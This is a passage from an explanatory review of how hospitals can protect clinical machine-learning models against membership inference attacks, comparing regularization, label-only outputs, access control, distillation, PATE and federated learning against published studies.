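Suriyakumar and colleagues reject giving rare patients weaker protection so that the model can learn more from them, because people who already have reason to mistrust hospitals would have to choose between a privacy leak and worse care. They suggest instead calculating each patient's actual privacy loss and adapting the clipping to it, since typical patients lose much less privacy than the worst-case guarantee allows.

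### Regularization, labels only and access control

Regularization (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay) is the option that sacrifices the least accuracy. It can even improve a model, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Jebreel and Sánchez it did so while also weakening LiRA. But it doesn't limit how much any one record influences the model, and it left a few patients highly exposed in the audit by Knolle and colleagues.

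A hospital can also return only the diagnosis and hide the probability. LiRA and RMIA need that probability, but an attacker without it can still exploit overfitting by guessing that every correctly classified record was in the training data. An attacker with many queries can also recover part of the hidden confidence by submitting slightly altered copies of a record and counting how often the diagnosis changes. Hiding the probability also deprives clinicians of useful information, since a 51% and a 99% chance of pneumonia call for different decisions.

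Access control restricts who can use the model without changing the model itself, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. The audit strongly recommends it, along with a check of each patient's risk before release, according to the Technical University of Munich. It makes sense for a model that only a hospital's own staff need, but it offers no protection once the developers publish the model or if an authorized user is the attacker. Limits on the number of queries do little against the attack that Knolle and colleagues studied, which needs one query per target, but they would hinder an attacker who sees only labels.

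The privacy guarantee of a finished DP-SGD model already covers every prediction, so queries don't use it up. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this correctly early in their review, but their discussion justifies query limits by saying that queries gradually use up the guarantee of a model trained with differential privacy. That happens only in a system that computes each answer from the raw data. A hospital that followed the later advice would switch off a protected model unnecessarily.

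### Training a student model on other data

In distillation, a hospital trains a teacher model on its patients' records and keeps that model private. The teacher labels documents from elsewhere, and the hospital releases only a student model trained to reproduce those labels. Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, used this method at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. They trained teachers on the institute's imaging reports and oncologists' notes to recognize outcomes such as whether a cancer had progressed. They trained the students on documents in MIMIC-IV, a research database from another hospital. For oncologists' notes, the student's AUC was above 0.90 for all three outcomes at both Dana-Farber and Memorial Sloan Kettering.

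The evidence on privacy is much weaker. The researchers deliberately overfitted a new teacher to 100 notes and compared these with 100 others. They trained a membership inference attack on 120 of the 200 notes and tested it on the remaining 80. The attack's AUC was 0.71 against the teacher (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82) and 0.55 against a student of that teacher (0.43 to 0.66).

But the student had failed to learn and gave the same answer for every note, so it could neither leak membership nor recognize a cancer. Nobody attacked the useful students, so the experiment doesn't show whether they are safe.

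Distillation probably gives the hospital's patients some protection, because the student model never trains on their notes. Details of a patient can still reach the student through the teacher's labels, and there is no formal bound on how much those labels reveal. Kehl and colleagues also tuned the students' settings on Dana-Farber patients, which is a second, narrower route. Distillation also shifts the direct exposure to the people in MIMIC-IV, whose records trained the released model.

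Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) adds the missing privacy guarantee. The developer trains each teacher model on a different group of patients, and the teachers vote on the label for each outside document. The developer adds random noise to the vote counts and gives the student model only the winning label. Each patient can influence only one teacher's vote. If 90 of 100 teachers agree, noise of a few votes can hide that influence without changing the result. Each new label weakens the guarantee somewhat, because it comes from teachers trained on private data.

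Mohammadi and colleagues report that studies using PATE, mainly to generate synthetic data, got better results than DP-SGD at small ε when they could divide the data. A hospital with 1,000 patients would have only 10 for each of 100 teacher models, too few to expect useful votes. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to use PATE because it needs public data, which they thought unrealistic to expect in health care. Kehl and colleagues did find suitable outside documents in MIMIC-IV, although that dataset is open only to approved researchers.

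### Why federated learning doesn't protect the finished model

Federated learning keeps each hospital's records on its own computers, but the records still shape the finished model. In the simplest version, each hospital calculates the average gradient on its own patients, and the server averages these gradients, weighted by the number of patients. This gives exactly the gradient that the server would have calculated from the pooled records, so the finished model has the same parameters and makes the same predictions. An attacker who queries the model can therefore run LiRA or RMIA as if the hospitals had pooled their data.

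The updates create a further risk during training, as Ziller and colleagues showed in their experiment with a dishonest server. Encryption that reveals only the hospitals' combined update can hide each hospital's contribution from the server, but it doesn't change the final parameters. Kehl and colleagues point out that the shared updates derive from private data, so sites may still face regulatory barriers. To protect patients from people who use the model, the hospitals have to add differential privacy to the training itself, which causes the same kind of accuracy loss.
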